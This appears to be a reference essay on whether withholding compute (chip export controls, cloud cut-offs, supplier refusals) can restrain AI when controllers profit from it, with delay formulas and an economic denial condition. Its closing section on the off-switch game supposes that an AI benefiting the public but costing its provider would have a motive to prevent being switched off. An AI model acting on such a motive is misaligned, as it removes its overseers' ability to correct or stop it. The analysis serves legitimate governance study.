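# Whether withholding compute can restrain AI that benefits whoever controls the compute

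## What is withholding compute, and who can do it?

Withholding compute is a proposed way to restrain an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or its developers, by denying the system the processing power it needs. This processing power, called compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A chip seller can turn down an order, a cloud provider can close an account, a government can refuse an export licence, and an AI company can limit how long its own model runs. Denial is the general term for refusing, cutting off or rationing compute for this purpose. A controller is whoever decides whether a given AI gets compute.

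Governments already withhold compute. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, and it updated the restrictions a year later. These are export controls, rules that require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries or users. Researchers have proposed wider uses, such as stopping developers who break safety rules. Every such proposal depends on people who can refuse to supply compute, and they often earn money or power from the AI they would have to deprive of it.

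### Training, inference and the need for chips

Current AI models consist largely of numbers called weights. During training, chips pass large amounts of data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve its outputs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe training as the most compute-intensive part of building a model in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They report that the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. Chips improved far more slowly, and developers made up the difference by buying more of them because more compute reliably gave better models.

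A finished model is a file of weights. Chips must combine the user's input with those weights to produce each answer, a process called inference. Withholding compute can therefore keep a developer from training a model or keep a trained model from running.

Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while a large training run, or a service with very many users, takes thousands or tens of thousands. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, so withholding compute is more effective against training and mass services than against a single stray copy.

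The leading AI companies now use enormous amounts of compute for both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the processing power of a company's mixed stock of chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly seventeen times as many as two years earlier. With one million, a company could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. A supplier that cut off OpenAI's compute would stop both the products that bring in money and the work on their successors.

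### Why compute can be refused

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI because it has four properties.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and buildings that use that much power show up in permits, power contracts and satellite images. But an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial site, and an image of a data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

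Compute is excludable, meaning that a holder can keep others from using it. Someone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it from whoever does, and the possessor can disconnect the network or the power. Nobody can cut off access to published data and algorithms this way. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are also rivalrous, because capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. A holder can therefore lose less by refusing a customer, since another customer can use the same chip.

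Compute can also be measured, which is hardly possible with the talent of a research team. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, so a government or a cloud company can set a numerical limit and check compliance.

The last property is a concentrated supply chain, and it is the one most likely to change with time. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the market shares:

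HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the individual firms. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. The machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits score 10,000, because only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory, scores 8,100, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does 90% of it. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, about the same as a market of seven equal-sized firms.

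That last figure is based on revenue from all cloud services, and ownership looks more concentrated when measured by AI chips. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimated that Google alone held about a quarter.

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility is knowing who is building and running large AI systems, for instance because cloud providers report their biggest customers. Allocation is steering compute towards some projects and away from others, as a government does when it pays for academic researchers' computing time. Enforcement is responding to people who break laws or norms, and some proposals go as far as building locks into chips. Withholding compute involves all three. A controller has to know whom it is supplying before it can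 refuse, and the paper describes withholding compute from a violator as allocation used for enforcement.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of collective ways to run AI, still starts its account of compute from the framework's four properties, and it counts cloud providers among the possible enforcers. But the framework covers how actors could withhold compute more than why they would. Sastry and colleagues use "policymaker" for both governments and decision-makers at AI companies, although the two groups stand to lose different things by withholding compute. Several of the nineteen co-authors worked at OpenAI. Four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, wrote a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, in which they call it healthy to suspect bias for this reason and warn that companies might try to capture any regulator that controls compute.

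### Down the supply chain

An AI chip passes through several hands before it does any work, and each of them can hold it back.

The chip designer comes first. Akimitsu attributes about 86% of AI accelerators, the chips that do the heavy calculation, to a single firm. The dominant designer, Nvidia, is very profitable. It reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, which means it kept about three-quarters of each dollar of sales after paying the direct cost of the goods.

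Nvidia relies on other companies, mainly TSMC, to manufacture its chips. Strong demand for AI helped TSMC earn a record quarterly profit in the autumn of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that demand still far exceeded supply and that customers kept increasing their requests, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

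Server makers then build the chips into racks. Dell (2026) says that it has a new rack running within six hours of delivery. Its backlog of AI orders stood at $132.3 billion, about six times what it had sold in the quarter. Dell says that it vets every order for customer quality and for access to capital, land and power. It therefore already screens buyers, though its criteria seem mainly to test whether they can pay and build.

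Cloud providers buy racks of servers and rent out time on them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) observed that almost all start-ups working on advanced AI had entered a "compute partnership" with a large US technology company. Google and Meta each own data centres and also have an AI laboratory.

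AI companies decide which models to train and which customers may use them. Governments are outside the supply chain but regulate it through licences. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, handles this licensing.

The timings in the table are inferences from how each business works.

| Controller | What it can refuse | How soon the refusal takes effect | What it earns by not refusing |
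|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | New chips | Months or longer; installed chips keep running | Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres |
| Factory | Production of a customer's designs | Months or longer, once stocks and half-finished chips run out | 郑 gives TSMC's quarterly revenue as $46.7 billion, 68% of it from high-performance computing |
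| Server maker | Finished racks | On the missed delivery date, for new capacity only | Dell reported $22.0 billion from AI servers in a quarter |
| Cloud provider | Running time, for training and inference | Minutes or hours after the decision | Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, most of it rent |
| AI company | Training runs, and access to its finished models | At once for copies it runs; never for weights that others already hold | Fees and a place in the race; OpenAI's products have around one billion users |
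| Licensing government | Permission to export chips | At the next shipment; delivered chips stay where they are | Trade, tax and influence, and under some US licences a share of the sales |

The suppliers that can cut off compute fastest are easier to replace. A cloud provider can stop a model within hours, but its customer can then look for another provider. ASML and TSMC are nearly impossible to replace, but a refusal by either would leave every existing data centre running. Replacement supply is the compute that an AI or its developer gets from someone else after a refusal. How much of it exists is hard to say. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, which suggests plenty of capacity elsewhere. But Sastry and colleagues found companies with multibillion-dollar budgets waiting months or years for large orders, and Wei describes a market where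 supply is still short.

The sums in the last column also overstate what a controller would lose by any one refusal. Its forgone gain is what it would have gained from the customer, minus what it can gain from the next-best use of the same chips. A seller with a queue like Dell's can often drop one buyer and serve the next at a similar price. The forgone gain is larger when the customer is unusually large, when the controller owns part of the customer, or when the AI is the controller's own product.

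### Whose AI is it?

Much therefore depends on whose AI the controller would be restraining.

Withholding compute from a rival's AI can benefit whoever withholds it. A government that keeps chips from a competing power, or a cloud company that turns away a competitor of its own AI lab, weakens a rival by doing so. Both have this motive whether or not the rival's AI is dangerous.

A compute provider earns rent for as long as a customer's AI runs. A provider that refuses to run the AI loses that income, while most of the benefit of a safer world goes to other people.

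When an AI company decides whether to withhold compute from its own AI, it considers the effect on its main product and its competitive position. It also knows the most about what the model can do, and it can switch the model off without anyone's permission.

The remaining case is an AI agent that earns money and uses it to pay for its own compute. Its account looks to the provider like any other customer's. There may be no company behind it that a regulator could fine or persuade.

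These cases overlap in practice. SpaceX has an AI laboratory, SpaceXAI, and according to Epoch AI it also rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Both companies are therefore its rivals as well as its customers, so SpaceX has commercial reasons both to cut off their models and to keep them running.

Some writers propose using compute to discipline AI systems directly. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that human punishments such as prison work by restricting energy and information. An authority could similarly punish a machine by limiting its electricity or compute budget, and could tighten the limit gradually. Switching the machine off would be equivalent to a life sentence, but the authority could correct a mistake by switching it back on. Observers can also measure a system's compute use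 from outside, even if they cannot follow its reasoning. Wiles sketches this idea in a few paragraphs and does not test it.

The scheme assumes, as Wiles says, that the machine's power outlets stay under human control. This is excludability again, and it mostly holds for now because people own the data centres and can cut the power. But Wiles's main example is a robot guard dog sold by a company that AI runs entirely. Such a company would have income from its customers and would buy electricity from a supplier. The supplier could cut the power, but it would lose a paying customer by doing so. Sastry and colleagues make a good case that controllers can refuse compute, but their four properties don't settle whether a controller will want to when the AI is making that controller richer or stronger.

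## How much compute must be withheld to hold an AI back?

Suppose for now that every controller is willing to refuse. The effect of withholding compute then depends on what the developer would have done with it and on how fast better methods reduce the amount the developer needs.

### Training, mass services and single copies

Withholding compute has the most effect on frontier training, which produces the most capable models of the day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. If an H100 chip in steady use performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a run that size takes about 32,000 H100s 90 days. With a fifth of the chips it takes fifteen months, and rivals will have more capable models by then. The developer also needs compute before the run starts. Epoch AI's *Keeping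 up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at a larger scale.

A shortage does less damage to a service with many users, because the work divides into small pieces. A company that loses half its inference chips can serve half as many users or move them all to a smaller model, so it loses income but keeps the AI. Losing that capacity can still hurt a company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, looked for capacity in Europe, mainly for inference.

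Inference can also replace some training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that a model can do better on hard tasks if it samples many answers or reasons for longer. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses this extra inference. A limit on training compute would miss the second model, and a limit on inference would catch it only if it runs on chips whose provider enforces the limit.

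Withholding compute has the least effect on a few copies of a model whose weights are already public. GLM-5.5, an upcoming model from the Chinese company Z.AI, will have roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At one byte each, the weights would take up 3,000 gigabytes, which would fit on 38 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A small company could rent that many, and perhaps so could an AI agent with its own income. Smaller models need far less hardware, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

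### How long the delay lasts

A simple formula gives the delay that denial causes. Let C be the compute that it takes today to train a model with a certain capability. Denial leaves the developer with a fraction f of C. Meanwhile the compute needed for that same capability falls a-fold each year, so after t years it is C/aᵗ. The developer reaches the capability when C/aᵗ has fallen to fC, which happens after

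delay in years = ln(1/f) / ln(a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose denial removes four-fifths of the compute, so that f = 0.2, and compute needs fall threefold a year. The delay is ln(5)/ln(3), or 1.46 years, which is about 18 months.

The result depends heavily on a. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. With a = 13, the same denial would cause a delay of only about 7.5 months. But Epoch's estimate is based on the price of using models, while a is the rate at which the compute needed to train them falls.

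The fraction f includes any replacement compute the developer finds. If controllers take away 80% of its compute and it replaces half of what it lost, f is 0.6, and the delay at a = 3 shrinks from 18 months to less than six.

### How fast compute needs fall

The price of a given benchmark score falls faster than the training compute needed to reach it, for several reasons. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites price declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and attributes part of them to better hardware and to pricing. Developers can also train a small model for longer, which raises the training compute but lowers the price of a given score because the model is cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices for a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year and that better algorithms account for about 3-fold.

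*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* has the most recent collection of figures for training itself, from October 2026, but its figure for language models rests on older data. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 each year. That figure covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

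Estimates that include post-training are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each level of capability, draws a line through those that reached it with the least training compute so far. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average, and the author expects about 20-fold for the following year. Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) puts the rate for all training compute at around tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold.

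That range is wide because the data are poor. Companies often do not disclose their training compute, and benchmarks stop being useful before anyone can track progress on them for long. The essay's author also doubts that efficiency could have kept improving tenfold a year for very long. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, although the two models are not very different in design. Better training data may explain much of the gain.

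The table applies the formula to Epoch AI's best guess, to the top of its range, and to the older threefold rate.

| Compute left after denial | Delay at a = 3 | Delay at a = 10 | Delay at a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| One fifth | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| One tenth | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| One hundredth | 50 months | 24 months | 14 months |

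Holding a developer back for years requires removing nearly all of its compute. For a three-year delay, controllers would have to remove 96% at a = 3 and 99.9% at a = 10. To keep the developer below a fixed level permanently, they would have to divide its remaining compute by a every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of a from 3 to 60 and warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors. If a single consumer graphics card were enough, compute controls would probably become infeasible.

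The formula may understate how well withholding compute works, because it assumes that a developer with few chips gets the full benefit of every new method. Some methods help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A developer confined to small runs would gain less from such a method than its rivals do. But it can also copy their discoveries, and MIRI's higher figures are for developers catching up this way.

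### A fixed level and a moving frontier

Each of these delays is the extra time a developer's models need to reach a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice build a biological weapon. The delays don't measure how far the developer trails its rivals, because the rivals keep improving in the meantime. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes two ways to measure that gap. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, and the other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Published gaps usually use the first measure, since the second requires a forecast.

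A small extension of the formula shows how the two come apart. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows g-fold a year. If the follower's compute grows just as fast, so that it always has the same fraction f, it stays

gap in years = ln(1/f) / ln(a × g)

behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts g at about 5 for the most compute-intensive models. With a = 3 and f = 0.2, the follower is always about seven months behind. But if denial freezes its compute while the leaders' continues to grow, the gap widens. After 18 months the follower has finally reached the level at which the leaders started, and it is 18 months behind. Denial therefore has a lasting effect on a race only if controllers keep it up as the leaders build more data centres.

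### What denial has done to Chinese AI companies

Chinese AI companies are the main test case, because the United States has restricted their supply of chips since October 2022. They have much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, according to Epoch AI.

Chinese models have nevertheless stayed fairly close to the American frontier. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, they trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The extended formula also gives a gap of seven months for a tenfold shortage of compute, with a = 10 and g = 5. This is only loose support, because a = 3 would give ten months and nobody knows a precisely.

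The figures for 2026 vary with the measure. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding. On cyber exploits it was well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The same article gives a British government estimate that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Many, but not all, of the leading open models are Chinese.

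*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. A small difference in scores can still amount to months of work. On Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5 scores 150, the four-month gap between open and closed models was 8 points, or about 5%.

The outlook for the Chinese companies worsened in late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that their models could fall up to nine months behind. The companies' own expectations are similar. Epoch AI noted in April that Tang Jie, who heads Z.AI, had said the gap with the United States might be widening. Moonshot has been using chips in overseas data centres, but a new US rule restricts access to them. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that if Moonshot lost this compute entirely,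 it would expect the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer.

If each release takes the same amount of compute and nothing else delays it, a doubled interval between releases means that Moonshot would lose about half of its compute supply. This inference rests on a forecast by unnamed people, so it is weaker evidence than a measured delay. The measured gaps are also limited as evidence, because Epoch AI's series starts after the first export controls and cannot show how close Chinese companies would have come with all the chips they wanted. It does show that several years of restricted access to chips left them months behind, and that they kept advancing.

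### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Critics argue that the controls defeat themselves. One commentator told the German broadcaster DW that US chip curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". A company with few chips has good reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and DeepSeek invented several. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, adds that Chinese companies publish most of their models. Many outside developers then build on them, so the whole field can improve near the frontier despite the chip shortage.

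The main reply is that efficiency multiplies whatever compute a company has. Epoch AI points out that if both sides adopt the same trick, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. American companies can read DeepSeek's papers, and they have more compute for testing new ideas. Scarcity would have to produce many advances that rivals cannot copy. If scarcity raised a company's rate of progress from threefold to fourfold a year, the 18-month delay in the earlier example would fall to 14 months.

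The objection is stronger when the goal is to delay a given level of capability than when the goal is to keep a lead over rivals. If every company adopts a more efficient method, their ranking stays the same, but a dangerous capability still comes within reach of a developer with few chips. A government that wants to stay ahead can therefore regard withholding compute as a success, while one that wants to prevent the capability regards it as a failure.

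Copying a rival's outputs is a more serious way around a compute shortage. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of the benefit of the compute used to build the stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that this can make a developer's compute several times more effective, which narrows a tenfold gap but probably does not close it. The results depend heavily on the size of the model being trained. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1, while a version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also cannot fully replace the trial and error by which models learn to reason.

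The US and Chinese governments are in dispute over distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy an Anthropic model. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture, according to CTech. China's commerce ministry replied that many US companies had distilled Chinese models, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

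AI companies can make distillation harder by blocking the accounts that do it or by keeping their best models private. This seems to have had some effect. One of The Business Times's sources said that better safeguards had helped delay GLM-5.5 and that the new chip restrictions could push it into 2027. But OpenAI and Anthropic cannot prevent distillation alone. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to other companies' models after those two shut it out.

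Chinese companies could also escape the shortage with domestic chips, though probably not soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, filled with Huawei's own chips, has the processing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about a twentieth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the controls, says that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

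It is also unclear how much the existing chips can do. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's processors and, Reuters reported, used them for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that "training" could mean the compute-intensive first stage or the later work that takes less compute, and that Huawei did not specify which.

Huawei's biggest difficulty is getting the fast memory that sits beside the processor, because foreign suppliers can't freely sell it to China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028, down from 73 times in 2026, and to get nine times as much processing power out of each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% as much processing power as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. Epoch AI forecasts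 in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It is less sure about later years, because Chinese factories will have had more time to catch up.

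## When does someone who profits from an AI gain by cutting it off?

Suppose that a controller cares only about its own gain. It will then withhold compute when

(1 − r) × s × p × H + q × F > g

This denial condition is this reference's own, but its parts come from the economics of crime, accidents and public goods. The letters have these meanings:

- g is the controller's forgone gain per year (it is unrelated to the growth rate g above).
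- p is the chance that the AI, if it gets the compute, does serious harm in a given year.
- H is the size of that harm in money.
- s is the share of the harm that falls on the controller.
- r is the chance that the AI finds replacement supply.
- q is the chance that an authority catches the controller supplying the AI.
- F is the penalty for supplying it.

The expected yearly harm is p × H. Refusing prevents only a fraction 1 − r of that harm, because the AI may find compute elsewhere, and only a share s of the prevented harm would have fallen on the controller. If the law forbids supplying the AI, refusing also avoids an expected penalty of q × F. The controller refuses when the harm and penalty it avoids add up to more than it gives up.

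Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, made the same kind of comparison. He assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different costs and benefits. A supplier could likewise keep a dangerous AI running without any ill will.

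When the AI belongs to a rival, g can be negative, and the condition then holds even if p is zero.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. A cloud provider would lose $2 billion a year by cutting off a customer's AI. The AI has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the provider would bear 5% of that harm. If cut off, the customer would have a 50% chance of getting replacement compute elsewhere.

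The expected harm is $10 billion a year. Cutting off the AI prevents half of it, which saves society $5 billion. The provider's share of that saving is only $0.25 billion, so without a penalty it keeps supplying. Society would be $3 billion better off if it stopped, even after subtracting all of the provider's lost income. (This ignores whatever the AI's users gain beyond the price they pay.)

The same gap appears in how dangerous the AI must be before a refusal pays off. Society gains from a refusal once p exceeds 0.4%, but the provider gains only above 8%. Between those levels, a selfish provider runs an AI that society would be better off without.

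Most of the gap comes from s. Published accounts of AI risk agree that s is low but don't estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, says that a developer that slows down for safety puts itself at a competitive disadvantage, while society at large gets the benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the company does not.

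A government that counts its citizens' losses as its own has a larger s than a company. For a country that would suffer a quarter of the harm, refusing would save $1.25 billion a year, which is still less than $2 billion. That calculation leaves out the harm to foreigners.

### How large a penalty has to be

The expected penalty must exceed $1.75 billion to change the provider's decision, because refusing costs the provider that much more than it saves. If an authority catches a quarter of offenders, the fine must exceed $7 billion.

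The penalty is not multiplied by 1 − r. A provider that is certain someone else will supply the AI prevents no harm by refusing, but it still avoids the fine. Penalties can therefore persuade a provider to refuse even when it says refusing would make no difference. But the AI will keep running unless the replacement supplier also faces a penalty.

For an offender who is indifferent to risk, only the product of q and F matters. A fine of $7 billion with a 25% chance of detection deters as much as a fine of $35 billion with a 5% chance. Becker points out that detection costs money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only transfers money. A government could therefore save money by catching few offenders and imposing very large fines. He also notes that ordinary criminals seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment, which in his theory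 means that they like risk. If chip companies respond the same way, a government would do better to spend more on detection.

Enormous fines also have a limit, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Shavell (1986) analysed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

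F therefore cannot exceed the controller's assets. A cloud company that owns $3 billion could lose at most $3 billion of the $7 billion fine, so with a 25% chance of detection its expected penalty would be $0.75 billion. The authority would have to catch it 58% of the time to deter it. If the company owned less than $1.75 billion, no fine would deter it even if detection were certain.

Legislators could instead make suppliers pay for the harm itself. This works like a fine that courts impose only if the disaster happens, so in the example q is at most 1%. A supplier would need assets of $175 billion before this liability changed its decision, and a court would also have to trace the disaster to its chips. Insurance alone does not solve this problem. In Shavell's example, the company has little reason to buy full cover because seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses beyond what the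 company could pay itself.

Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. A company that takes care then avoids liability entirely, whereas under strict liability taking care only makes an accident less likely. By analogy, a law that protected providers from liability once they had made specified checks on customers might influence providers too small to be influenced by a law that made them pay for any harm.

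### What a chip shortage changes

How much a seller loses by refusing a sale depends on who else wants the chips. Suppose a customer orders $4 billion of chips that cost the seller $2 billion to make. If nobody else would buy them, refusing the order costs the seller $2 billion. If another buyer would pay 5% less, refusing costs only $0.2 billion. With the other numbers unchanged, refusing still saves the seller $0.25 billion in expected harm to itself, so it gains by refusing even without a penalty.

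The queues of buyers at TSMC and Dell suggest that many sellers were close to this position in 2026. A shortage also makes it harder for the refused customer to find another supplier. If r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the seller's saving rises to $0.4 billion.

The table changes one number at a time in the worked case.

| Situation | Controller's yearly saving from less harm | Forgone gain | Fine needed if q = 25% |
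|---|---|---|---|
| Worked case | $0.25 billion | $2 billion | $7 billion |
| No replacement supply (r = 0) | $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Replacement almost certain (r = 0.95) | $0.025 billion | $2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Controller bears a quarter of the harm | $1.25 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Chip shortage | $0.25 billion | $0.2 billion | None |
| The AI is the controller's main product | $0.25 billion | $20 billion | $79 billion |

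A shortage is an unreliable safeguard, because the seller gains only $0.05 billion by refusing, and that gain disappears if it estimates p at below 0.8%. A customer that other sellers have turned away may also outbid the next buyer in the queue, which raises g again. A shortage does little to restrain a company that runs its own AI, because renting its chips to someone else, even at a good price, might earn far less than its main product does.

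### One willing supplier is enough

So far r has been a fixed number, but it depends on what other suppliers do. Suppose ten suppliers could each run the AI, and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing. The probability that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one supplier refuses, the probability that at least one of the other nine agrees is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

| Suppliers that could run the AI | Chance that all refuse if each refuses 90% of the time | Chance that all refuse if each refuses 99% of the time |
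|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

These figures assume that any one supplier has enough chips, which is realistic for running a few copies of a finished model but less so for a frontier training run. They also assume that suppliers decide independently. If all ten relied on the same official list of barred customers, they would mostly refuse together, and they would also miss the same customers.

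Hirshleifer (1983) studied the economics of such situations in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The amount of an ordinary public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Under his weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. He found that people come closer to providing enough under this rule than with ordinary public goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* and confirmed that free riding, or leaving the effort to others, is least common under the weakest-link rule.

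This is more encouraging than the 35% figure, and the denial condition shows why it could apply to compute. Suppose a supplier would forgo $0.4 billion by refusing, and the other numbers are the same as in the worked case. If it is sure everyone else will refuse, r is zero and refusing saves it $0.5 billion, so it refuses. If it expects a 61% chance that someone else will supply the AI, refusing saves it only about $0.2 billion, so it supplies. Ten such suppliers might all refuse or all supply, depending on what they expect of each other, which is why an agreement among them could matter.

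But when refusing means forgoing a gain of $2 billion, each of them would supply the AI even if it knew that the others would refuse. Compute also differs from Hirshleifer's chain, where nobody profits from a broken link. If nine suppliers refuse an AI developer, it can offer the tenth a higher price, so each refusal makes the next one more expensive. The developer can also look for a supplier with too few assets to fear a fine.

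### When the person at the switch is not the person harmed

Cutting off compute is one way to switch an AI off. In AI safety, the standard model of switching off covers whether the machine would allow it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the plan and wait for the human to either let it continue or switch it off.

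Suppose a robot believes its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a rational human will allow the plan only when it is good for her, so waiting is worth 6 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, the robot never loses by waiting and strictly gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. The robot lets her use the off switch because her decision gives it information about the plan's value to her.

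The robot has less reason to wait for the human's decision if it is very confident or if the human makes mistakes. For example, a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that if a designer makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, it becomes easier to switch off but less useful.

In this game, the human decides whether to let the AI continue based on what its plan is worth to her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second human to future work. In the worked case, running the AI is worth $1.75 billion a year to the cloud provider but costs society as a whole $3 billion. If the AI asks the provider whether to continue, the provider will say yes, so the AI's perfect obedience does not make the people it may harm any safer.

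An AI that tried to serve everyone would not solve this, because the proof that the robot should defer depends on the robot wanting what the person at the switch wants. The provider's approval would be weak evidence about harm to others, so the AI would have less reason to rely on it. If the AI benefited the public but lost money for its provider, the provider would switch it off, and the AI would have a motive to prevent that.

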